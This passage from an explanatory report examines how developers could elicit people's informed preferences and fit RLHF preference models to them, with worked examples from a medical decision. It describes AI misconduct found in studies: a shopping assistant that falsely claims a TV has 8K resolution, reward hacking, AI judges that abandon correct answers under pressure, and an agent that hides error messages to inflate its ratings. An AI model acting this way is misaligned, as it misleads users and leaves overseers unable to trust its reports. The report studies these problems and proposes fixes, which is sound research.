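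Carlsmith has some sympathy for another argument, that a person who knows everything has nothing more to learn from the world, so the remaining decisions are theirs. But those decisions may be as hard as before. If Hume is right that Ruth can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts she knows now, she won't be able to work it out from the rest of the facts either. A developer could also require Ruth to be calm or to imagine the options vividly, but would then have to explain why her calm judgement counts for more than her frightened one.

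The developer could instead let the person's actual attitudes decide. If Ruth trusts a month's wait more than the headphones, that would settle which procedure to use. But Ruth may be as torn about the procedures as she is about the treatment. Telling her to resolve this by the best procedure is like telling a committee that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them by the best rule. This option also gives special authority to people's desires about their own desires. Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire, and it is not obvious why the second desire should always take priority.

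People may also choose badly. Some would pick a procedure that stops early and leaves them permanently deceived. Others would reject a procedure they had always trusted if they learned it would make them give up something they cherish. That seems a sensible reason to reconsider, but if the procedure's result is final, they can't use what they cherish to criticise it.

That suggests consulting a person's idealised attitudes about procedures. But this is circular, since someone has to idealise her before asking which idealisation she prefers. Perhaps a procedure could be justified if people who had been through it approved of it. Carlsmith replies that this test is far too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips might well describe the experience as seeing the light. All three of Ruth's procedures could pass this test too. After the headphones she may insist that nobody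 should decide without them, and after the quiet month she may be glad that nobody tried to frighten her.

Adding more checks still leaves the choice of standpoint arbitrary. If ten copies of Ruth were to think for a thousand years, one could ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or why nobody is checking the hundred.

Carlsmith concludes that a hypothetical self has authority over a person only if the person chooses to grant it. He thinks there can still be wide agreement without a single correct answer, so procedures need not all be equally good. For example, few of the people he could plausibly become would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so putting all his resources into eating bricks would be a mistake for him, even if those possible selves disagree about much else.

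### Telling insight from manipulation

Two of Carlsmith's cases suggest that a developer would find it difficult to rule out procedures that manipulate people while keeping those that give them insight.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce between microscopic machines. They compute something it cannot explain to him but compares to happiness and abstract jazz. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which the enhanced self says would be a terrible mistake. By assumption, he would agree after the same enhancement, but he can't tell beforehand whether it would show him something precious or turn him into an alien. He also asks what an ant would want if it had full information. Someone could perhaps build a vast mind out of an ant, but it would be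 strange to treat that mind as the authority on what the ant really values.

In the other case, which involves no science fiction, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now regards the book as brainwashing, but once converted she would think it had shown her a better way to live. Her informed preferences are selfish if the idealisation procedure includes reading the novel, but not if it leaves the novel out.

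One possible test is whether the influence would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince Ruth of anything, her agreement with him would carry little weight. But the test would also flag people's attachment to whichever town they come from, which few would call manipulation. It also misses the novel, which works because of its content.

A record of how someone's preferences changed may not help either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who wants an AI system never to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one, he becomes a believer and wants more. Bob rates the first exposure at minus 100 and, as a believer, rates each later one at plus 100. A system that adds up his ratings as they occur therefore gets a positive total from the third exposure onward.

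This looks like manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems desirable. Bob could instead be a boy who hates his first piano lesson and comes to love music. The numbers would be the same, so telling the cases apart requires a judgement about conspiracy theories and music.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) include reflective endorsement among their limits on AI influence. They measure it by how much the person, judging by their preferences at the end, would have wanted things to go differently. The converted egoist would easily pass this test. Their other limits include caps on how much a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. A strict cap could keep the novel away from the altruist, but it might also keep the boy from his piano lessons, so somebody has to decide how much change to allow.

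The line is clearest where there is an independent fact. If an assistant raises Ruth's fear by telling her that 20 in 100 patients lose their hearing, it has misled her, whatever she thinks of the conversation afterwards. In such cases, Enoch's comparison with an ordinary watch supports the developer.

### Four practical responses

Suppose Ruth now asks an assistant for a straight answer about whether to have the treatment. Developers could respond to the problem in at least four ways, each leading the assistant to do something different.

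#### Correct only factual and instrumental errors

The assistant could make sure that Ruth knows the frequencies, correct any mistake about how to get what she wants, and otherwise accept her priorities. Based on the fact sheet alone, the harm is 12 and the benefit is 20, so the assistant would recommend the treatment.

This is the most modest response, and Sobel's reply supports it well. But a developer who adopts it must decide whether the facts include what deafness feels like. If they do, and the headphones convey that feeling accurately, the harm comes to 30 and the assistant should recommend against the treatment.

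Correcting inconsistency also involves a choice. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues for settling on rules of rational preference before deployment, because it is easy to find some that most people accept. Otherwise an AI system may just imitate a person's oversights. One method it describes prevents circular preferences by filling in answers. If a patient prefers pills to surgery and surgery to waiting, the program records that she prefers pills to waiting.

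But the patient from the previous section would also say that she prefers waiting to pills. If the program asks her to compare pills with surgery, then surgery with waiting, it ranks pills first. If it instead asks her to compare surgery with waiting, then waiting with pills, it ranks surgery first. Most people may agree that her preferences shouldn't be circular, but that doesn't settle which of her answers to discard.

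#### Let the person choose the procedure

The assistant could describe the three procedures and ask Ruth which she trusts. If she picks the headphones, it recommends against the treatment. If she picks the fact sheet or the month, it recommends going ahead.

This seems right for a decision about her own body, but it assumes that she has a stable view about procedures and that the assistant's description of them doesn't determine her choice. It also leaves open when she should choose. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Letting Alice decide doesn't settle which of the two requests the assistant should follow.

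Always siding with the earlier self also has problems. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant encourages him to become one, he will hate the life it helped him choose.

#### Act only where several procedures agree

If the risk were 1 in 100, Ruth would accept the treatment after any of the three procedures, so the assistant could recommend it. If the risk were 4 in 100, the assistant could advise against the treatment. At the real risk of 2 in 100, it would recommend neither accepting nor refusing, but it could still tell her that the treatment is worth having if she thinks hearing loss is less than 10 times as bad as relief is good.

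Carroll and colleagues work out a strict version of this idea, in which the standpoints are a person's possible states of mind. They call a way of acting unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as the system doing nothing, judged by the preferences the person would have in each state they could end up in. Among these ways of acting, they look for one that can't be improved by one state's standard without doing worse by another's. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. Kanwal and Tran object that real cases would often turn out the same way. It is also odd to give Bob the conspiracy theorist a veto, when only the system's actions would make him a conspiracy theorist.

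The result also depends on which procedures are on the list. Suppose a fourth team has Ruth spend a week in the headphones, after which her figure is 25. The harm at a risk of 1 in 100 is then 25, and the procedures no longer agree about the safer treatment. Following the majority wouldn't be much better. Two of the original three procedures favour the real treatment, but adding the week in the headphones splits them two against two, and adding another variation on the headphones would reverse the majority.

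The developer must also say what counts as doing nothing. If the clinic will treat Ruth unless she objects, an assistant that makes no recommendation may still affect what happens to her.

#### Treat the choice as a political one

*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that alignment is better understood as justified governance than as matching preferences. On this view, preferences are evidence about what a system should do, but not the final standard. Patients, doctors and the wider public might then agree on rules for medical assistants. The rules might, for example, require assistants to always give the frequencies, to offer the headphones without pressing anyone to use them, and to leave the final decision to the patient when reasonable procedures disagree. Under those rules, the assistant would explain the risk and offer Ruth the headphones, but wouldn't tell her whether to have the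 treatment.

A company that uses any of the other responses still has to choose default settings for everyone. It has to decide, for instance, whether the headphones count as information and which procedures need to agree. A public process would at least let people see and contest those choices. Within the rules, the assistant could still correct factual errors and let patients choose how they want to reflect.

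But rules that suit most patients may not suit Ruth, so following them isn't the same as finding out her informed preference. This response also assumes that people can agree on a fair way to make the rules. If the people making the rules need to be informed about deafness, somebody has to decide whether they should wear the headphones.

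## Eliciting preferences after people have been informed or have reflected

When a question is unfamiliar, people tend to form a preference as they answer, from whatever considerations come to mind. Psychologists call this preference construction. Because of it, a developer who has settled on a specification still cannot assume that people's answers report preferences they already had. Ruth has probably never compared losing her hearing with relief from her symptoms, so she may form her figure of 6 only when a researcher asks for it.

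### How the question shapes the answer

Besides the effects of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues point to another sign, from decades of experiments, that people construct their preferences when asked. They sometimes choose option A over option B but give B the higher score. A developer who collects choices could therefore train a model towards different answers than one who collects ratings from the same people.

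People also rate inconsistently when producing data for training AI systems. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version. These are extreme cases, but across three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

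Ghafouri and colleagues classify the greeting scores as non-attitudes, or answers that don't reflect an opinion, because the greeting gave raters nothing to have an opinion about. A briefing can help a rater who is torn between real considerations, but not one who answers only because the form requires it.

Raters may also lose track of what they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare AI answers and explain each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps, and some explained why the rejected answer was better. One participant rejected a passage that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate".

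The page never showed the two answers together, so some people may have forgotten unfamiliar text. The swap also came after the choice, so it doesn't show that the choice was careless. But it does mean that raters can invent their explanations. The treatment specification calls for raters to give a reason, and staff would do better to have them write down what matters to them before they see answers A and B. Wu suggests a similar safeguard.

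Using AI judges does not remove the problem. Most of the fifteen language models Wu tested detected the error when someone calmly attributed to them a choice they had not made. But when someone pressed them to change their answers, the typical model did so about 91% of the time.

It is still possible to elicit informed preferences, but the developer has to choose good conditions for people to construct them in. If Ruth has to construct her preference anyway, she could base it on how often hearing loss occurs or on the order in which two answers happen to appear. The table compares four ways to choose these conditions.

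| Procedure | In the treatment case | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual briefing | Raters read the fact sheet, then compare A and B | Writing and updating a sheet for every topic | The sheet's author decides the result |
| Hindsight | Raters see how patients fared after each answer, then compare | Waiting for outcomes or simulating them | The simulation is wrong, or the outcome was lucky |
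| Guided dialogue | An AI interviewer asks raters for reasons and suggests considerations | A long conversation with each person | The interviewer supplies the preference |
| Repeated choices | Raters choose between many pairs of options | Designing questions that reveal something | Regular mistakes look like preferences |

### Briefing people before they rate

Medicine has the best evidence on briefing. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) pooled 209 randomised trials (107,698 participants) of materials that explain the options and help patients work out what matters to them. Compared with usual care, these aids raised knowledge scores by 12 points out of 100, about the same as in the smaller review described earlier. They also nearly doubled the proportion of people who judged the risks accurately.

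The most relevant result for a developer is that patients with an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that fitted their informed values. If 40 in 100 did so under usual care, 70 in 100 would with an aid. This estimate comes from only 21 of the trials, and the reviewers were less certain of it than of the gains in knowledge. Aids made no difference to how much people regretted their decisions. Perhaps many would have chosen the same thing anyway, or people come to accept whatever they chose.

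Briefing people for any one decision takes little time. Using a decision aid during a consultation added only a minute and a half. But an AI assistant answers questions on almost every subject, and each subject needs its own briefing sheet. The trials also tested facts and exercises about values together, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the facts alone.

### Rating with hindsight

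Raters could judge an answer after seeing the actual outcome or a simulated one, instead of being briefed on what could happen. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a training method based on simulated outcomes.

They argue that customers who rate a shopping assistant straight after the conversation are in effect reporting how well they expect the purchase to turn out, so the assistant can raise its rating by changing what they believe. Suppose a television that meets a customer's needs is worth 1 to them and one that doesn't is worth −1. If the true chance of getting a suitable set is 50%, the purchase is worth 0 on average. An assistant that convinces the customer the chance is 90% raises the value the customer expects to 0.8, although the television is no better. In hindsight simulation, a separate process predicts the outcome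 without seeing the conversation, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop where the assistant knew each product's features and the customer didn't. In one case, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two sets had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438. A third cost $1,010, but its resolution was unknown. The assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer the cheapest set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

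Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two assistants. Everyone rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. In the table, true utility is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
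|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were equally happy with both assistants until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can reward misleading advice, and that hindsight can correct this. The training ratings came from a language model playing the customer, but in all ten scenarios of a separate check, it chose the same shop as most human participants.

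However, the experiment was simpler than most real decisions. The researchers told each participant what to want, so hindsight only had to correct factual mistakes. Also, participants who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so that rating couldn't penalise an assistant that had discouraged them from buying a good product.

Hindsight also works less well when serious harm is rare. Suppose 100 patients receive the reassuring answer A and have the treatment. The 98 who keep their hearing give the answer 5 out of 5, and the 2 who lose it give it 1, for an average of 4.92. Answer B worries people a little, so they rate it 4.8 whatever happens. Training on these ratings would favour A, even though most informed raters want B. Raters would need to see how all 100 patients fared, which would make the procedure much more like a briefing.

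Another difficulty is that a simulation of Ruth's life after hearing loss must predict how well she would adjust, so whoever builds it has to take a view on one of the questions that separated the three procedures.

### Guided dialogue

Someone can know all the facts and still not have worked out what they care about. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), a five-step system that helps people work this out through conversation. In their first study, people defined "respectful" behaviour for a computer-controlled character that picks apples on a small grid, where it and three other characters each own an orchard.

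1. **Clustering.** A program sorts recordings of the character's behaviour into groups of similar ones and picks the most typical recording from each group. The person therefore sees varied examples and not near-duplicates.
2. **Critique.** The person says whether the character was respectful in each example, and why.
3. **Hypotheses.** A language model reads these critiques and suggests which features the person is relying on, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard. It also suggests features they haven't mentioned. The person says which ones matter, and returns to the critiques if this has changed their mind.
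4. **Uncertain cases.** The language model estimates how likely the person is to call each of a second set of recordings respectful or disrespectful. Its uncertainty is 1 minus the difference between the two probabilities. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.2, and if they are 0.55 and 0.45, it is 0.9. The system asks about the most uncertain recording, then repeats the step until the uncertainty falls below a set level.
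5. **Reward.** The language model reads the whole conversation and labels new behaviour as respectful or not. It thus serves as the reward function, the rule that scores behaviour during training. Blair and colleagues tested how well the labels matched people's own but did not go on to train a character with them.

Both studies recruited participants from the University of Waterloo, 21 for the apple orchard study and 9 for the study of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to harm. To save time, each person went through the critique and uncertain-case loops at most once. Everyone then labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers checked each method's predictions on 20 they had not used for training.

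The main comparison was a language model that received examples chosen the same way and the person's explanations, but not the reflective dialogue. The researchers also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person, either separately for each participant or on everyone's labels together. For the orchard, the table gives balanced accuracy, which weights respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing scores about 50%.

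| Method | Orchard, 21 people | Car dilemmas, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations without dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The gains over the version without dialogue were 9 and 12 percentage points, though the second is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 4 to 27 points). IRDA needed only four labelled examples in the orchard and six in the car study, but with 30 labels the simple networks did much better on the car dilemmas. Participants agreed with each other more about the cars than about respect, which probably helped the network that pooled their labels. The participants were thirty people from one university, so the results don't show how the method would work for the public. The language model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations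 old.

The gain is also hard to attribute to reflection. The dialogue gave the language model more of each person's own words, which could improve its predictions even if nobody had reflected. Participants also labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. If the system suggests that picking up rubbish is respectful and the person agrees, the system will later predict their labels better, whether the suggestion helped them notice something they already cared about or gave them a new idea.

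This is the earlier problem of telling insight from manipulation. A developer can check later whether the changes last. During the conversation, they can at least record which considerations came from the person and which came from the system.

Reflection exercises without AI give some independent support. *Clarifying Values*, a meta-analysis covering trials of 43 methods for helping patients work out what matters to them, found a small benefit from explicit exercises, which reduced choices that conflicted with patients' values by 4 percentage points.

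### What choices convey that instructions miss

Dialogue relies on people putting their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people do this. They asked 267 Americans to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 new choices. One agent, using Claude Opus 4.5, saw only a person's earlier choices, and another saw only their written instructions.

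The agent that saw choices correctly predicted 74% of the new decisions, and the one that saw instructions predicted 71%. An agent with no information about the person predicted 65%, so choices improved accuracy by 9 percentage points and instructions by 6. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions if they came from difficult pairs or from pairs designed to reveal common departures from standard economic theory. With two easy choices, the agent reached only 68%, because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way.

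Much of the problem lay in how the descriptions were written. When Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from their 13 choices, an agent using that description reached 73%. People also had little idea which method suited them. Where one agent did better than the other, only 56% of participants had picked the better one to act for them, which is not clearly better than chance.

Participants could see every prize and probability, so missing facts did not cause this gap. But being informed is only half of the definition, and some of their choices may have contained errors of reasoning. In one of the designed sets of questions, someone may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances in the first by four, which should not change the ranking under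 expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The more often people showed such patterns, the greater the advantage of the agent that saw their choices.

Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. If so, their choices are a better guide than their written instructions. But if the pattern in their choices is a mistake they would want to correct, an agent that predicts those choices well is predicting the mistake, and their written instructions might be closer to their informed preferences even though the instructions score worse. The experiment can't show which explanation is true because it used people's later choices as the right answer. A developer could show people two of their choices that conflict and ask whether they want to change either.

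### What stated priorities leave out

People who rate AI answers usually lack relevant facts, as well as the words to say what they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people said they wanted with what they rewarded in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 people in the analysis first rated how important it was for an AI model to be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then talked to several models and gave scores out of 100 to 29,347 answers.

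The researchers chose a feature of the text to represent each of seven qualities, such as cautionary phrases for safety. People who gave a quality higher priority did not, on average, give more credit for its feature than other people did. Length was the strongest predictor of the ratings, although the survey had never mentioned it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, other things being equal.

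People who said they prioritised a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on it. The match was missing when factual and informative answers were measured by counting numbers and capitalised words. That count doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so the missing match doesn't show that people fail to reward what they say they value. Concrete requests were also informative, since people who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in others.

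People's stated priorities seem to be about the qualities they perceive in an answer, and those perceptions can be wrong. Participants saw longer answers as more factual, so someone may sincerely put accuracy first and still reward a long answer full of mistakes. Their rating is then an uninformed judgement, and their stated priority is too general to correct it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* adds that PRISM's written descriptions of an ideal AI were "top of mind" answers, averaging 40 words. Even truthfulness, which 49% of people asked for, meant sourced claims to some, expert opinion to others and unpopular views to others still.

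People's choices and statements aren't informed by default, but each can help correct the other. A developer could use a person's stated priorities to decide which facts to show them, then use their choices to learn how much those facts matter. Suppose a rater says she puts accuracy first, and she gives a long answer 80 and a short one 70. The developer therefore shows her that the long answer contains two false claims, and she lowers its score to 45. The drop shows how heavily she weighs the errors against the answer's other merits.

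### Who writes the briefing

All these procedures let someone decide what people consider, most obviously the author of a briefing. Here are two summaries of the treatment.

- The treatment increases the number of patients who get relief by half, and 98 in 100 patients keep their hearing.
- Only 20 in 100 patients get relief they would not have had anyway, and one patient permanently loses hearing for every ten who benefit.

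Both accurately describe the same numbers, yet Ruth might well accept the treatment after the first and refuse it after the second. What the author leaves out matters as much. A sheet that says many people adjust to hearing loss and one that doesn't could both pass a fact-check.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that one-sided arguments systematically shifted people's judgments. People rated how plausible an answer to a common-sense question was, with or without an AI-written argument for or against it. The researchers had first picked the model whose arguments people found most convincing, so the experiment measured the effect of persuasive arguments, not of a typical briefing.

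Medical standards offer some protection. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) lists balanced information, a basis in scientific evidence and disclosure of conflicts of interest among the areas the standards cover. Disclosure is the easiest to check, and it matters for AI assistants because a company that sells one has an interest in what raters learn about its answers. Balance is much harder to check. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, a review of 40 articles, found little clarity about what counts as balanced or how to tell.

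A developer who can't write a neutral briefing can still measure how much the briefing changes raters' answers. Two people with opposing views could each write a briefing, with a third party checking the facts, and the developer could randomly assign each rater to read one of them. Suppose 65 in 100 raters want answer B after reading the first briefing and 85 in 100 after the second. Most raters want B in both groups, so the developer can train on B with some confidence. But suppose raters are asked whether the assistant should recommend the treatment, and 60 in 100 say yes after one briefing but only 40 after the other. The majority view then depends on which briefing raters read, and the developer should not call either majority the informed preference.

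Raters could also read both sheets, or watch two AI systems argue for opposite answers, as in debate. This makes it harder for one author to control which facts raters see, although raters may still be swayed by whoever writes better. An AI system could write a sheet for every question, which would solve the problem of cost. But if the developer uses the model it is training, that model's mistakes and omissions will shape the judgements meant to correct it.

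## Fitting a preference model to people's judgements

Developers fit a preference model to briefed raters' judgements to predict how those raters would judge other answers. They usually fit it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden score, called its reward. The further one answer's reward exceeds another's, the more often people choose it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the formula, which for the treatment question becomes:

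P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the patient's question, and r(x, B) is the reward for answering it with B. The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero gives 50%. Reversing the formula turns a probability p into a reward difference of ln(p/(1 − p)). Since 80% of informed raters choose B, this gives B a reward advantage of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Only the difference has meaning, because rewards of 101.39 and 100 predict the same choices as 1.39 and 0.

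To fit the model, the developer looks for rewards that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss, which training tries to reduce:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

The loss is close to zero if the model scores the chosen answer far above the rejected one, and large if it ranks them in the wrong order. For the informed raters, the average loss is 0.69 when the model scores A and B equally, 0.50 when B leads by 1.39, and 0.65 when B leads by 3. A lead of 3 fits the 80 who chose B slightly better but fits the 20 who chose A much worse, so training settles on a lead of 1.39.

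The preference model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the answer's score. Training on one question also changes its scores on others, so when raters prefer B because it states a side effect, similar answers about other drugs score higher too.

### From rewards to an assistant

The developer then trains the assistant to maximise this quantity, averaged over patients' questions:

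average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The assistant, π, assigns a probability to each possible answer y to a question x, and π₀ is the starting model. The reward is averaged over the answers the assistant produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero if they haven't moved. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the assistant may drift towards answers that exploit errors in the preference model, which is called reward hacking.

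The best possible assistant under this objective gives each answer with a probability proportional to the starting model's probability of giving it, multiplied by e^(r/β). If A and B are the only possible answers, the odds of B after training are therefore the odds before training multiplied by e^(B's advantage/β). The table shows how often the assistant gives B after training if the starting model gives each answer half the time.

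| Raters | B's reward advantage | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All informed | 1.39 | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| All uninformed | −0.85 | 30% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| Half informed | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |

When β is 1, the assistant's answers split in exactly the same proportions as the raters' choices. With a weaker penalty, the assistant gives the majority's answer more often than the raters chose it, so a 70 to 30 majority among raters can determine what nearly every patient reads.

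In the half-informed pool, 80% of informed raters and 30% of uninformed raters choose B, so B wins 55% of the comparisons. Its advantage is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The preference model therefore learns a near tie, although the two groups clearly favour opposite answers. It would learn the same advantage from raters who all found the two answers almost equally good.

When raters are almost evenly split between two answers, the trained assistant's choice depends much more on the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives A three times as often as B, and β is 0.5. Training on informed raters' judgements raises B to 84% of answers, but training on the mixed pool's judgements raises it only to 33%.

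Direct preference optimization, the best-known method that skips the preference model, doesn't avoid this because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. The newer practice of training models on problems with checkable answers doesn't avoid it either, because no program can check whether a patient should receive A or B. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers now combine that kind of training with preference models over many rounds.

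### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the preference model. It could be the rater's income, the instructions they received or, in the treatment case, whether they know about the side effect.

They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to assign any rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. In the fitted model, each answer's predicted average chance of winning equals its actual one. Answers with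 higher rewards have higher predicted averages, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

The Borda count picks the majority's preferred answer when there are only two, but it can pick a different one when there are three. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people ranking colours. The same can happen in the treatment case. Suppose the developer adds answer C, a rambling version of A. Three informed raters rank B first, then A, then C. Two uninformed raters rank A first, then C, then B.

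| Answer | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Three of the five raters are informed and put B first, yet A has the most wins. The fitted reward for A is about 0.31 higher than for B, which implies that 58% of raters prefer A to B, when in fact 60% prefer B. If the developer had left out C, B would have won. Making most of the raters informed is therefore not always enough for their first choice to win, and developers should choose the voting rule deliberately.

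Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. Suppose reading about the grant takes 1 point from each of 80 richer students and gives 20 points to each of 20 poorer students. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 points per student on average, but wins only 20% of comparisons. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a similar case where the strategy with the highest total value loses because it doesn't come first on any single question.

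Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. Tired raters who misjudge all answers equally might meet this condition, but ignorance of the side effect does not, because it lowers B's apparent value without lowering A's. They showed that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone.

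They propose that the preference model learn a distribution of rewards for each answer, with a wide spread where hidden context makes people disagree. One version learns a mean and a variance, and its predicted probability that B beats A is the probability that a random draw from B's distribution exceeds one from A's. They tested the idea on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without giving the models the criterion used for each comparison.

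An ordinary preference model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick an assistant into giving one. The best distributional model, which predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, cut this to 13% when the researchers used the first percentile as the answer's score. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. When they used the average instead, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, so the benefit came from the cautious scoring.

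In the treatment example, cautious scoring would penalise answer A if informed raters thought it dangerous, but it would also penalise answer B if uninformed raters found it alarming. It might favour a bland answer that nobody minds. The developer can tell from a wide spread of scores that people disagree, but not which of them know the facts.

The spread can also be impossible to measure. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers can't reveal hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the possibility that some apparent disagreement comes from making people choose when they have no preference. A developer can guard against both problems by asking raters to rank three or more answers and allowing ties.

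### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, the source of the earlier log-file cases, models a rater who sees some evidence, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers whichever outcome seems better given that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's verdict as a judgement of what really happened, so it trains the agent to make its work look good to the rater.

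Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, a failed one −5, and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts fail, so an agent that leaves error messages visible averages 0.5 points per attempt. An agent that hides them produces a clean log whenever it fails. The rater thinks a clean log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure and otherwise means the agent didn't try, so the rater values it at −0.5. The agent that hides errors therefore appears to average 2.75 points per attempt, although its true average is also 0.5.

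The paper calls this deceptive inflation, which means raising the rater's score by making the rater overestimate the work. The opposite fault, overjustification, is giving up real value to stop the rater underestimating the work. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole hour with a supervisor on last week's work and leave no time to plan the next step. Suppose the same events always produce the same evidence, and an agent is best by the rater's score but not in reality. Compared with a truly best agent that the rater would score lower, it must commit at least one of these faults.

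A developer who knows what the rater believed can correct for those beliefs when fitting the rewards. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected method found it in three. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. The correction can't always work. For example, if a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, no number of comparisons will show how much the rater minds the suppression.

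Later work has tried to make the correction more practical. A person rarely has a belief about every step an agent took, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model only beliefs about a few features that matter. In one early experiment, raters watching a video thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. If the developer knows this, it can attribute their approval to grasping the ball, which is what they meant to reward. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent people's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this on raters. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) defines the evaluation error as the apparent average minus the true average. This error is 2.25 points for the agent that hides failures.

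### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead

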